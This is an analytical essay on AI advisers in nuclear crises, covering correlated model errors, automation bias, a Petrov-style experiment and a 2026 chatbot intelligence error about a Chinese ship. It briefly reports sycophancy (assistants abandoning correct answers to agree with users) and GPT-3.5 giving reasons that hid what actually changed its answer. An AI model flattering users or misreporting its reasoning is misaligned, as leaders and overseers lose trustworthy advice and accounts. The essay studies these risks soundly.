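Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program good enough to test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs, including programs written by different companies' models and in different languages, had the same geometry error. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

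Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removes mistakes that only one member makes but does little against mistakes that most members share. If one of three AI advisers from different companies reported a missile launch that hadn't happened, the other two could outvote it, but voting might not help if all three misunderstood what a launch of that kind meant.

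### Ten copies of one adviser

A government might hope to fix an unreliable adviser by running it many times, or by buying several. The value of doing so depends on the effective number of advisers, which is how many independent advisers the group is worth. For N equally accurate advisers whose errors all have correlation r with one another, it is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Averaging N independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of random error, by N. If the estimates have correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N instead, so the group does only as well as the smaller number of independent advisers in the formula. As N grows, the result approaches 1/r and stops there:

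| Correlation | 2 advisers | 10 advisers | 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a small language model bet against one another on the answers to factual questions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 5, 20 or 40 copies made no real difference. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

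The test questions were built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other questions. Still, Begin and colleagues found one cause of the similarity that probably applies more widely. Developers usually finish a model by training it toward answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75.

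The same training step cut the larger model's error rate from 32 to 22 percent. By the joint-failure formula, two copies would both have been wrong about 20 percent of the time before the training and 18 percent after it. A government using one copy to check another would therefore see hardly any improvement, even though the model's error rate fell by almost a third.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

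Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models from many developers. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

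Whether two AI advisers make the same mistake matters more when they recommend options than when they judge warnings. When the only answers are "attack" and "no attack", two judges who are both wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often both are wrong. When there are many possible responses, two AI advisers may recommend the same bad one.

More accurate models agree more often because they are right more often. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases if their errors are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance before comparing 130 models. The more capable models still made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison left out pairs from the same developer. Harder questions increased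 the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain most of it.

Forecasting is closer to what a nuclear adviser would do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate probabilities for 568 questions that already had answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise", and cites earlier research that put the correlation between individual human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

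These correlations should not be used in the joint-failure formula, though. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 0.5 too low whenever the event happened and 0.5 too high whenever it did not. Some of the correlation therefore reflects ordinary uncertainty about the future. The models were also old by 2026.

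Newer models show a similar pattern in law, a very different field. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A president with 15 AI advisers would have the same difficulty knowing which to believe.

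Researchers disagree about how much it helps to buy models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models on estimation problems, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Begin's experiment and Kim's larger survey both found some benefit from variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only modest diversity among models from 20 providers. It also points out that diversity is a relation between models, so it can't be measured by examining one model alone. A government that wants two AI advisers to check each other therefore has to test them on the same cases.

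### People who read the same briefing

Human advisers make correlated errors too. A president's advisers read the same intelligence, have often trained on the same doctrine, and may owe their jobs to agreeing with one another. The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe how close-knit groups suppress doubts to stay united, and the Bay of Pigs invasion was one of his main examples. Shared information may help explain why most of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes in 1962 and why sober officials misread Brezhnev in 1973.

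If the errors of a president's advisers had a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, ten advisers would be worth 3.6 independent ones. The real number is probably lower, because advisers sit in the same room and hear the same briefing, and the forecasters studied did not. Even so, a group of officials may well be worth more than any number of copies of one model.

Impairment, unlike doctrine, can affect one person without affecting the others. Nixon's drinking did not make Kissinger more likely to misread the same report. The people who are not impaired can also notice the problem, which is how several of the historical workarounds began.

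Two officers are more likely to misread the same warning if they are tired at the same time. Suppose each misreads 5 percent of warnings when rested and 25 percent when tired, and each is tired half the time. If their tired nights fall independently, they will both be wrong about 2.3 percent of warnings. If they are always tired on the same nights, the figure rises to 3.3 percent. If they sleep in shifts so that one of them is always rested, it falls to 1.3 percent. A government whose officers tire together could therefore cut joint errors by more than half by staggering their sleep, without making either officer more accurate overall.

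### Do people and machines err together?

There is good reason to expect language models to share errors with the people they advise. Developers train models on human writing, so the models may learn those people's misconceptions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem tripped up people and models in similar ways. For example, both did badly at working out that soup left on a table gets colder. Spiro found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT existed, overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five categories of question, so it is suggestive at best.

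Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's. It was 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for a set of questions about future events. On the second set, however, both the people and the model had squared errors of around 0.5, twice what they would have had by answering "50 percent" every time. The 0.96 is therefore poor evidence of how closely competent forecasters' errors correlate.

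The best evidence that humans and AI models make different errors comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, each of which could list up to five diagnoses per case. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, a physician included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. The models were more likely to share a wrong answer with one another than with a physician.

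The physicians' and models' errors were correlated, however. A physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49 percent of cases and the best model missed it in 34 percent. Both missed it in about 24 percent, compared with the 17 percent expected if their errors had been independent. The joint-failure formula gives a correlation of about 0.3, and the worst model's figures give almost the same result. The mixed groups succeeded because this correlation was low enough, and perhaps also because medicine has tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so those who are wrong often disagree with each other while those who are right give the same answer. A judgment about whether an attack is real has only one wrong answer, so everyone who errs gives the same one.

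People and models also seem to have trouble with different tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, the human participants were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on questions about images. The order was reversed for the models, which answered 98 percent of the mathematics questions and 83 percent of the image questions correctly. The two groups answered somewhat different questions, so only the order is comparable. If the pattern held for nuclear warnings, a duty officer might easily see what a model had missed on a radar display, while the model might detect inconsistent numbers in a report.

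When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between two advisers' errors can double how often both are wrong. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) give an invented example in which a clinician errs in 9.5 percent of cases and a model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, but a correlation of about 0.1 raises this to 1.5 percent. Amoei and colleagues also warn that the errors may stop being independent once the clinician and model begin to exchange advice.

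### What this does for the impaired leader

Amoei and colleagues attribute human failure partly to physical causes such as fatigue, whereas a model fails because of its data and the way it produces text. This difference supports the fairness argument better than a comparison of error rates does.

Suppose a sober leader misreads 100 of 1,000 warnings and an AI adviser misreads 80, including 60 of the same ones. The adviser would correctly read only 40 of the 100 warnings the leader misreads. Now suppose that drinking makes the leader misread another 200 warnings, chosen at random from those he would have read correctly sober. The adviser would correctly read about 196 of these. The leader's error rate would rise from 10 to 30 percent, but the share of warnings both misread would rise only from 6 to 6.4 percent.

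An AI adviser may therefore be good at catching a drunk leader's errors but poor at catching errors that come from conventional wisdom. This conclusion rests on invented numbers, and it assumes that the leader is sober enough to listen and that drink causes random errors. An angry leader's errors may not be random, and the model may share them, because the human writing it was trained on contains plenty of anger at adversaries. Deadlines could also affect both the leader and the model, since GPT-5.2 escalated much more readily in Payne's games when time was short.

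A sober aide has the same advantage over a drunk president, so the AI adviser adds something only where it is right and both people are wrong. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyzes a rule in which a person and a machine judge the same case and, if they disagree, a second person decides. In its simulations, when people's errors were strongly correlated with one another and only weakly with the machine's, this rule beat both the machine alone and a majority vote among people, even in some cases where the machine was less accurate than the people. When the correlations were reversed, the rule never beat both. An AI adviser could therefore be worth having in a White House where people tend to make the same mistakes, even if each of them is a better judge than the AI.

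If a decision-maker knows exactly how an AI system's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them will help. Nobody can know this for real nuclear attacks, which makes Byun and Wilder's analysis especially relevant to nuclear advice. They ask when someone can be certain of gaining from an AI forecast whose quality is uncertain. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, its forecasts only need to track the truth at least slightly. If the correlation is positive, the overlap between the errors must be smaller than the AI's guaranteed link to the truth multiplied by the share of the person's own judgment that is noise.

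A leader whose judgment is mostly noise can therefore tolerate a good deal of overlap between their own errors and an adviser's and still be sure to gain, while a rested expert can tolerate much less. This supports the fairness argument for the leader it usually describes, but does not support extending it to a well-staffed president. It also suggests that the choice of baseline affects both how accurate an adviser must be and how much its errors must differ from the leader's.

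Instructions can make a model's errors less like a person's, but not reliably. Byun and Wilder tried several, including telling GPT-5 to argue against the usual view. For the social science experiments, that instruction changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34, although the model also became less accurate. None of their other instructions produced a negative correlation.

A leader who overlooks the overlap will become too confident. As in the example of the tired leader, a detection by a radar that is right 95 percent of the time should raise his estimate of an attack from 10 to 68 percent. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy agrees, he should raise it to 98 percent. But if the second system is an AI adviser that has only read the radar report, its agreement adds no evidence and he should stay at 68 percent. A leader who needed to be 90 percent sure before responding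 would then respond only because he had counted the same evidence twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines it as one reason why people with AI help can do worse than they should.

### Similar models in two capitals

Correlation between advisers on opposite sides could be more dangerous than correlation between a leader and his own adviser. Suppose an American and a Chinese submarine collide, and each government asks its AI adviser whether the other side did it on purpose. If both models have learned from similar texts to suspect intent behind naval accidents, the same error will lead the American adviser to blame China and the Chinese adviser to blame the United States.

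Suppose each side's adviser would mistake 5 percent of accidents for attacks. If their errors are independent, both will do so in 0.25 percent of accidents. With a correlation of 0.7, which Begin and colleagues found for copies of one model, both will do so in 3.6 percent, or 14 times as often. The chance that at least one errs falls from 9.8 to 6.4 percent. With similar advisers, fewer accidents would thus lead to any false alarm, but many more would lead to false alarms on both sides.

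Trading independent human errors for correlated AI errors would probably be a mistake. When one side misreads an event, the other can still calm things down, as Brezhnev did after the American alert in October 1973. If both sides believe that the other has attacked, each will see the other's preparations as confirmation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a warning by Meserole that an accident with a military AI system would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if the other side took it for aggression. It would be harder still if the other side's own AI adviser kept classifying the accident as deliberate.

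Economists and computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm "monoculture", after the planting of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the usual worry that a more accurate algorithm may improve decisions in normal conditions but fail everywhere at once after an unexpected shock. A nuclear crisis is very far from normal conditions. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) calls monoculture in a military setting a "predictable single point of failure" and recommends several different models for each task, partly because an enemy who obtains a copy of a model could learn how it behaves. An enemy with a copy of a nuclear adviser could search at leisure for false signals that fool it.

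*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the problem and that a quick analogy with agriculture proves little. But it is about decisions such as hiring and lending. Its reasons for doubting that monoculture shuts more people out of jobs do not carry over to two governments that react to each other, because one government's mistake can make the other's more dangerous, which is not true of employers.

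Better reasons to doubt the danger are that two governments would probably not use identical advisers and would supply them with different secret intelligence. The same model can also give different advice to different countries. For example, nuclear recommendations were much more common for North Korea than for the United States. Shared habits also need not be aggressive. If both models tended to treat collisions as accidents, their correlation would make it more likely that both governments stayed calm, but also that both missed a real attack.

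It is unclear how similar the advisers in Washington and Beijing would be. In the Colombian law test, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 answered much like the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and models tended to resemble others of similar ability more than others from the same company. The comparison included correct answers as well as errors, so some of the similarity arises only because good models are often right. Still, the result suggests that a Chinese developer and an American one, working separately, can end up with very similar products.

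### Correlations nobody has measured

None of these studies used nuclear warnings. Researchers have not measured how often a leader and a language model misread the same warning, whether sleep loss or alcohol changes that overlap, or how strongly the errors of a president's human advisers are correlated. They also have not measured whether American and Chinese models, each advising its own side, misread the same event. Crisis games without right answers can show that two models recommended the same strike, but not that both were wrong.

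The experiment with rested and tired teams could supply some of them if the leader, each staff member and the AI adviser all recorded a judgment before talking to one another. It would easily detect a strong correlation. If the leader and the adviser each misread 10 percent of 390 warnings, they would both misread about 4 of the same warnings if their errors were independent, and about 25 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

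A weak correlation would be much harder to find. In the example of easy and hard crises, the shared difficulty would make the human and the AI both wrong about 7 warnings instead of 4, a difference that could easily be luck. A test that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals has the same problem. A hospital would reject a model if the model and the clinicians were both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

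## How leaders use the advice they are given

The calculations about joint failures assume a leader who follows a fixed rule, such as always deferring to the adviser or acting only when the two agree. Real leaders accept some advice and ignore some, often according to what they already believe. Knowing how often the leader and the adviser err, separately and together, is therefore not enough to predict how well the pair would do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same leader's decisions with and without AI advice.

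### What advice can change

Advice can correct or mislead a leader only when he and the adviser disagree. Let A be the share of cases in which he is wrong and the adviser is right, and B the share in which he is right and the adviser is wrong. If he accepts a fraction c of the good corrections and a fraction d of the bad ones, his error rate with advice is:

p(h) − cA + dB

Here p(h) is his error rate alone, so advice helps him only if cA is larger than dB.

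In the earlier example of two advisers and 1,000 harmless events, the accurate adviser could correct 56 of the leader's errors and mislead him 6 times, so he would make fewer errors even if he accepted its corrections at random. The independent adviser could correct 85 errors but mislead him 135 times. He would make fewer errors with its advice only if he were more than about 1.6 times as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one.

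Automation bias raises d. Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgment, lowers c.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad advice. In an error of omission, the user does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. With an AI adviser, the first could cause a false alarm error and the second a missed warning error.

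The USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, has been cited as an example of algorithm aversion. On this account, its combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The Navy's investigation suggests a slightly different explanation. The system's data showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, so they may have misread the data rather than distrusted it. In either case, the crew already expected an attack, and the correct data did not prevent the shooting.

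*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. If heads of government follow the same pattern, a leader who has had a few briefings and sometimes uses a chatbot may be more prone to automation bias than one who has never used AI.

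In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to both biases. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and lessons about AI made the difference, but they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they answered a survey of about 12 minutes without the pressure of a crisis. The result is encouraging for the officers who would brief a president, but few presidents have had similar training with AI.

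Making the adviser more accurate may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an adviser gives bad corrections on 100 of 1,000 events and the leader accepts 20 percent of them, which adds 20 errors. If a better adviser gives only 40 bad corrections, but the leader trusts it enough to accept 60 percent of them, it adds 24. The leader might still make fewer errors overall, because he would also accept more of its good corrections, but he would be worse at noticing when it failed.

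### A test modeled on Petrov's alarm

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early warning indicators that they could interpret for themselves. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

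Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that Tao had written but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. For one group, the AI system was reliable in all four practice crises, while for the other it failed badly in one, rating a low-risk situation as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

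With no AI advice, 8.8 percent of people launched. The share was 31.4 percent among those who had seen only reliable advice from the AI system, and 9.1 percent among those who had seen it fail once.

These percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the result depends on 11 launches in one group compared with three and four in the others. With groups this small, reliable-seeming advice could raise the launch rate by about 5 to 41 percentage points. If the true increase is in the middle of that range, the advice led about a quarter of the people who would otherwise not have launched to do so.

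That quarter is an estimate of d, the share of bad corrections that people accept. At that rate, the independent adviser in the earlier example would cause 34 new errors per 1,000 harmless events, and the leader would have to accept at least 40 percent of its good corrections to make fewer errors overall. The fifth crisis tested the harm from bad advice, but it could not measure how many good corrections people accept, because the AI system was wrong and the indicators were right. A fair trial of an adviser would also need cases in which people misread the indicators and the AI system is right.

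The experiment had no group that received the same warning from a human expert. Participants may have deferred to the AI because it was confident and had a good record, in which case a general could have misled them just as easily. Tao acknowledges this, and also that 68 percent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Participants also had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, whereas Petrov had to report whether an alarm was real.

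Real leaders might rely on the system less than these participants did, because they would take more care with millions of lives at stake and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they might instead rely on it more, because they would be under more stress and might have had months of good advice from it rather than four practice crises. A real system might also weigh thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to check.

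Results from the group that saw the AI system fail suggest that letting leaders watch their adviser make a serious mistake in an exercise would be a cheap precaution. Tao's test could not show whether this would also make them ignore a correct warning. If it reduced their use of correct advice (c) as much as their use of wrong advice (d), it would only replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

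Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched when it had no AI advice. When the advice seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the early warning indicators as its reason and did not mention the advice. Across all five crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than people did, while the difference for GPT-4 narrowly missed Tao's threshold for significance.

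Both models are long out of date and ten runs is a small sample, but the result should still worry a government that plans to have one AI adviser check another. If the second model reads the first one's conclusion, it may repeat the error and give reasons that make its agreement look independent. Tao recommends running such systems so that neither sees the other's output.

### Advice the leader already agrees with

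*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. The participants included former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. In groups, they played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had only ordinary intelligence and discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, faked videos and cyberattacks, and the third added automatic warnings of possible bias.

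Participants said they trusted AI output when it supported their view and tended to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. They expected real leaders to do the same, except that a leader who was unsure of himself might rely too heavily on the system. Some also worried that leaders given a precise-looking forecast, such as a low probability of war, would take risks they would otherwise avoid.

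This is weak evidence about how often selective trust occurs. It rests on what participants said about themselves and about leaders they imagined, and includes no count of how often groups accepted or rejected the AI system's output. The organizers also designed the exercise to provoke such reflections. But the pattern is plausible, because people treat human advisers and newspapers in much the same way.

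A leader who accepts advice only when it agrees with him sets both c and d to zero. He makes the same decisions, and so the same errors, as he would without an adviser, but he is more confident. With the independent adviser, he would still mistake 100 of 1,000 harmless events for attacks, and he would be more certain about the 15 on which the adviser agreed with him.

Language models can contribute to the problem by agreeing with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested five AI assistants and found that they often changed correct answers when a user questioned them, and shaped their answers to fit the user's stated opinions. One cause is training on people's ratings, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o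 because it had made the model too flattering. Developers have since worked on the problem, so a government would need to test the particular model it planned to use.

Sycophancy can turn independent errors into shared ones. Suppose that the leader tells the independent adviser what he thinks before asking for its opinion, and that it sometimes gives way when it would otherwise have disagreed. Over 1,000 harmless events, of which the leader gets 100 wrong, this would happen:

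| How often the adviser gives way | Adviser's errors | Joint failures | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| Half the time | 125 | 58 | 0.45 |
| Always | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In this example the leader is the better judge, so the adviser makes fewer errors as it becomes more sycophantic and copies him more. A test that counted only the adviser's errors would show an improvement, even though the number of errors that neither of them catches almost quadruples in the second row.

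This weakens the best case for giving an AI adviser to a drunk leader. In the earlier example, the adviser correctly read about 196 of the 200 extra warnings he misread because he was drunk. If it deferred to him half the time, it would contradict him on only about 98, and he would still have to accept its reading over his own.

Human staff flatter leaders too. Workshop participants recalled officers and intelligence officials telling superiors what they wanted to hear. The remedy is fairly simple, at least with a machine. An aide can put the question to the model without mentioning the leader's opinion, and the leader can write down his own judgment before he sees the answer. But someone would have to enforce this procedure, since a president could query the model himself at any hour and tell it that the Russians were obviously attacking.

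### Would an impaired leader listen?

The fairness argument depends on an impaired leader taking good advice, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether he would. In 2016 Jan Häusser and colleagues kept volunteers awake for a night and then gave them advice on an estimation task. The tired volunteers gave the advice more weight than rested ones did, especially when the adviser was only moderately competent. When the adviser was highly competent, the tired volunteers' accuracy also improved more than that of the rested ones.

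This supports the fairness argument, since the people who most needed good advice gained the most from it. But the tired volunteers also gave extra weight to the less competent adviser. A leader who simply defers more raises both c and d. This helps him if his adviser is the accurate one from the earlier example and hurts him if it is the independent one.

An earlier experiment by Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) had a different result. People supervised a simulated control system with help from an automated aid that diagnosed faults. After a long time awake, they checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully and showed less automation bias, although they did worse on a simultaneous second task. Perhaps they knew they were tired and tried to compensate. A president with ten minutes to decide has less opportunity to do that, and neither experiment involved a decision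 about war.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner have linked fear with feeling uncertain and anger with feeling certain. If the workshop participants were right that unsure people lean on AI, a frightened leader would defer to it more and an angry one less. This would be unfortunate, because anger is more likely than fear to make a leader take risks, and an angry leader might dismiss the advice that could restrain him.

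The effect of alcohol is harder to predict. If drunk people respond mainly to whatever is most obvious, as research on alcohol myopia suggests, a drunk president might follow a large red warning on a screen and ignore the caveats below it. The layout of the advice could then matter more than its accuracy. He might also not ask for advice at all, since impaired people often feel fit to decide.

### Do people do better with AI help?

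Far more research exists on ordinary tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly of the kind that predates today's language models. In October 2026 they published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They compared the combination of person and AI with the person alone, and also with whichever of the two did better alone:

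| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The numbers are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI help did better than about 70 percent of people without it.

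The first row is the relevant one for the fairness argument because it compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Critics of AI advisers sometimes cite the second row, which instead helps decide whether to leave out the person or the AI. Suppose an exhausted leader working alone misreads 30 percent of warnings, an AI system misreads 10 percent, and the leader with the system's advice misreads 16 percent. The advice cuts the leader's errors almost in half, though the leader still does worse than the system alone. Someone who cared only about minimizing errors would let the system decide, but a government that has ruled this out can still reasonably want its advice.

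In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people alone was large where the AI alone was better than the people, but not where it was worse. This fits the fairness argument's example of a drunk or exhausted leader, who is more likely than a rested expert to do worse than the AI, and so more likely to gain from its advice. In the 2024 analysis, however, the combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, perhaps because people who know a task well can tell when to ignore a machine.

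Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains when the AI explained its advice, and when people and AI divided the work instead of both doing all of it. They caution that these patterns do not prove cause and effect. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations often left out what had changed its answer, and explanations like these could do harm.

The results varied enormously from one experiment to another, so the average gain is a poor guide to any single use. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. "People alone" usually means an individual without the staff and procedures that surround a president, so the first row is better evidence about a leader who decides alone than about an actual US president.

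An average can also hide rare disasters. The AI system that seemed reliable in Tao's experiment was right in four crises out of five. Someone who always followed it would have had a respectable score, but would have started a nuclear war with North Korea in the fifth crisis. An AI adviser's effect on the worst decisions matters much more than its effect on the average one.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that contained a chatbot's error. CNN revealed the incident on September 18 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified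 the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Armed troops were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source told Lillis and Cohen that the report "almost started a war". The account comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the danger is hard to judge. A boarding might have led only to an angry protest from Beijing.

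Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the evidence at hand contradicted the chatbot. It is less true of the officers who planned the boarding, because they may not have known that AI was involved. They trusted a report in the usual format, which is the danger Shanahan saw in unlabeled AI output. Training leaders to be skeptical of machines does not help when they think a person wrote what they are reading.

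People acted on the error but also caught it, though late, so the incident shows human correction as well as human error. Nobody has explained publicly what made the officials look again. The system worked, but only just, if a routine check found the mistake, whereas the next false report might get through if the discovery depended on one officer happening to be suspicious.

The incident should also be compared with intelligence errors made before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", who passed on claims without asking where they came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical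 weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

The ship incident does not show that analysts with AI make more mistakes than analysts without it. Testing that would require comparing the rate of false reports before and after analysts began using chatbots. Even a lower error rate might not be safer if AI also increased the number of reports. If analysts without AI wrote 1,000 reports and got 2 percent wrong, they would produce 20 false ones. If AI cut the error rate to 1 percent but tripled the number of reports, they would produce 30, and the officials who check them would have a third as much time for each report. Sources told Lillis and Cohen that AI had already put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster.

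### Accurate facts and bad choices

Slovic and Lin (2026) also worry about the speed and volume of information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argue that an AI system could help cause a nuclear war just by giving leaders information faster than they could digest it, which would worsen the ordinary weaknesses of human judgment. The system would not have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or even get a fact wrong.

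The main evidence is a survey in which a smaller nuclear strike on Iran seemed merciful when compared with a larger one. Each of the nearly 3,000 participants first saw only one nuclear option. Among those offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent of those offered a strike that would kill two million. Although participants had clear casualty figures, a twentyfold difference in deaths hardly affected their choices. When they later saw both options, support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

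Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information cannot by itself make leaders give suffering its proper weight. This seriously limits the fairness argument, because even perfect accuracy in reading warnings would not reduce psychic numbing. It is less clear that AI would make the problem worse, since the survey did not involve AI and the president's existing strike plans already encourage the same comparison. A well-designed adviser might even reduce numbing by describing what each strike would do to a particular city, or by always listing the option of doing nothing.

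An adviser that recommends options also helps to choose which ones the leader compares. The survey suggests that adding a smaller nuclear strike to a list that had contained only a large one could make a leader more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if the adviser estimated the deaths from both correctly. Checking the adviser's facts would not reveal this effect, so testers would have to give similar leaders different lists and compare their choices.

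## Standards other than the impaired leader

An AI adviser that judges better than an exhausted president may still not be worth installing. Sleep or a second person might deal with the exhaustion better than a machine. The risk of nuclear war might remain too high even with the adviser. Or the adviser might be accurate and still make the president's decisions worse. Each possibility calls for a different standard, and an adviser can meet one and fail another.

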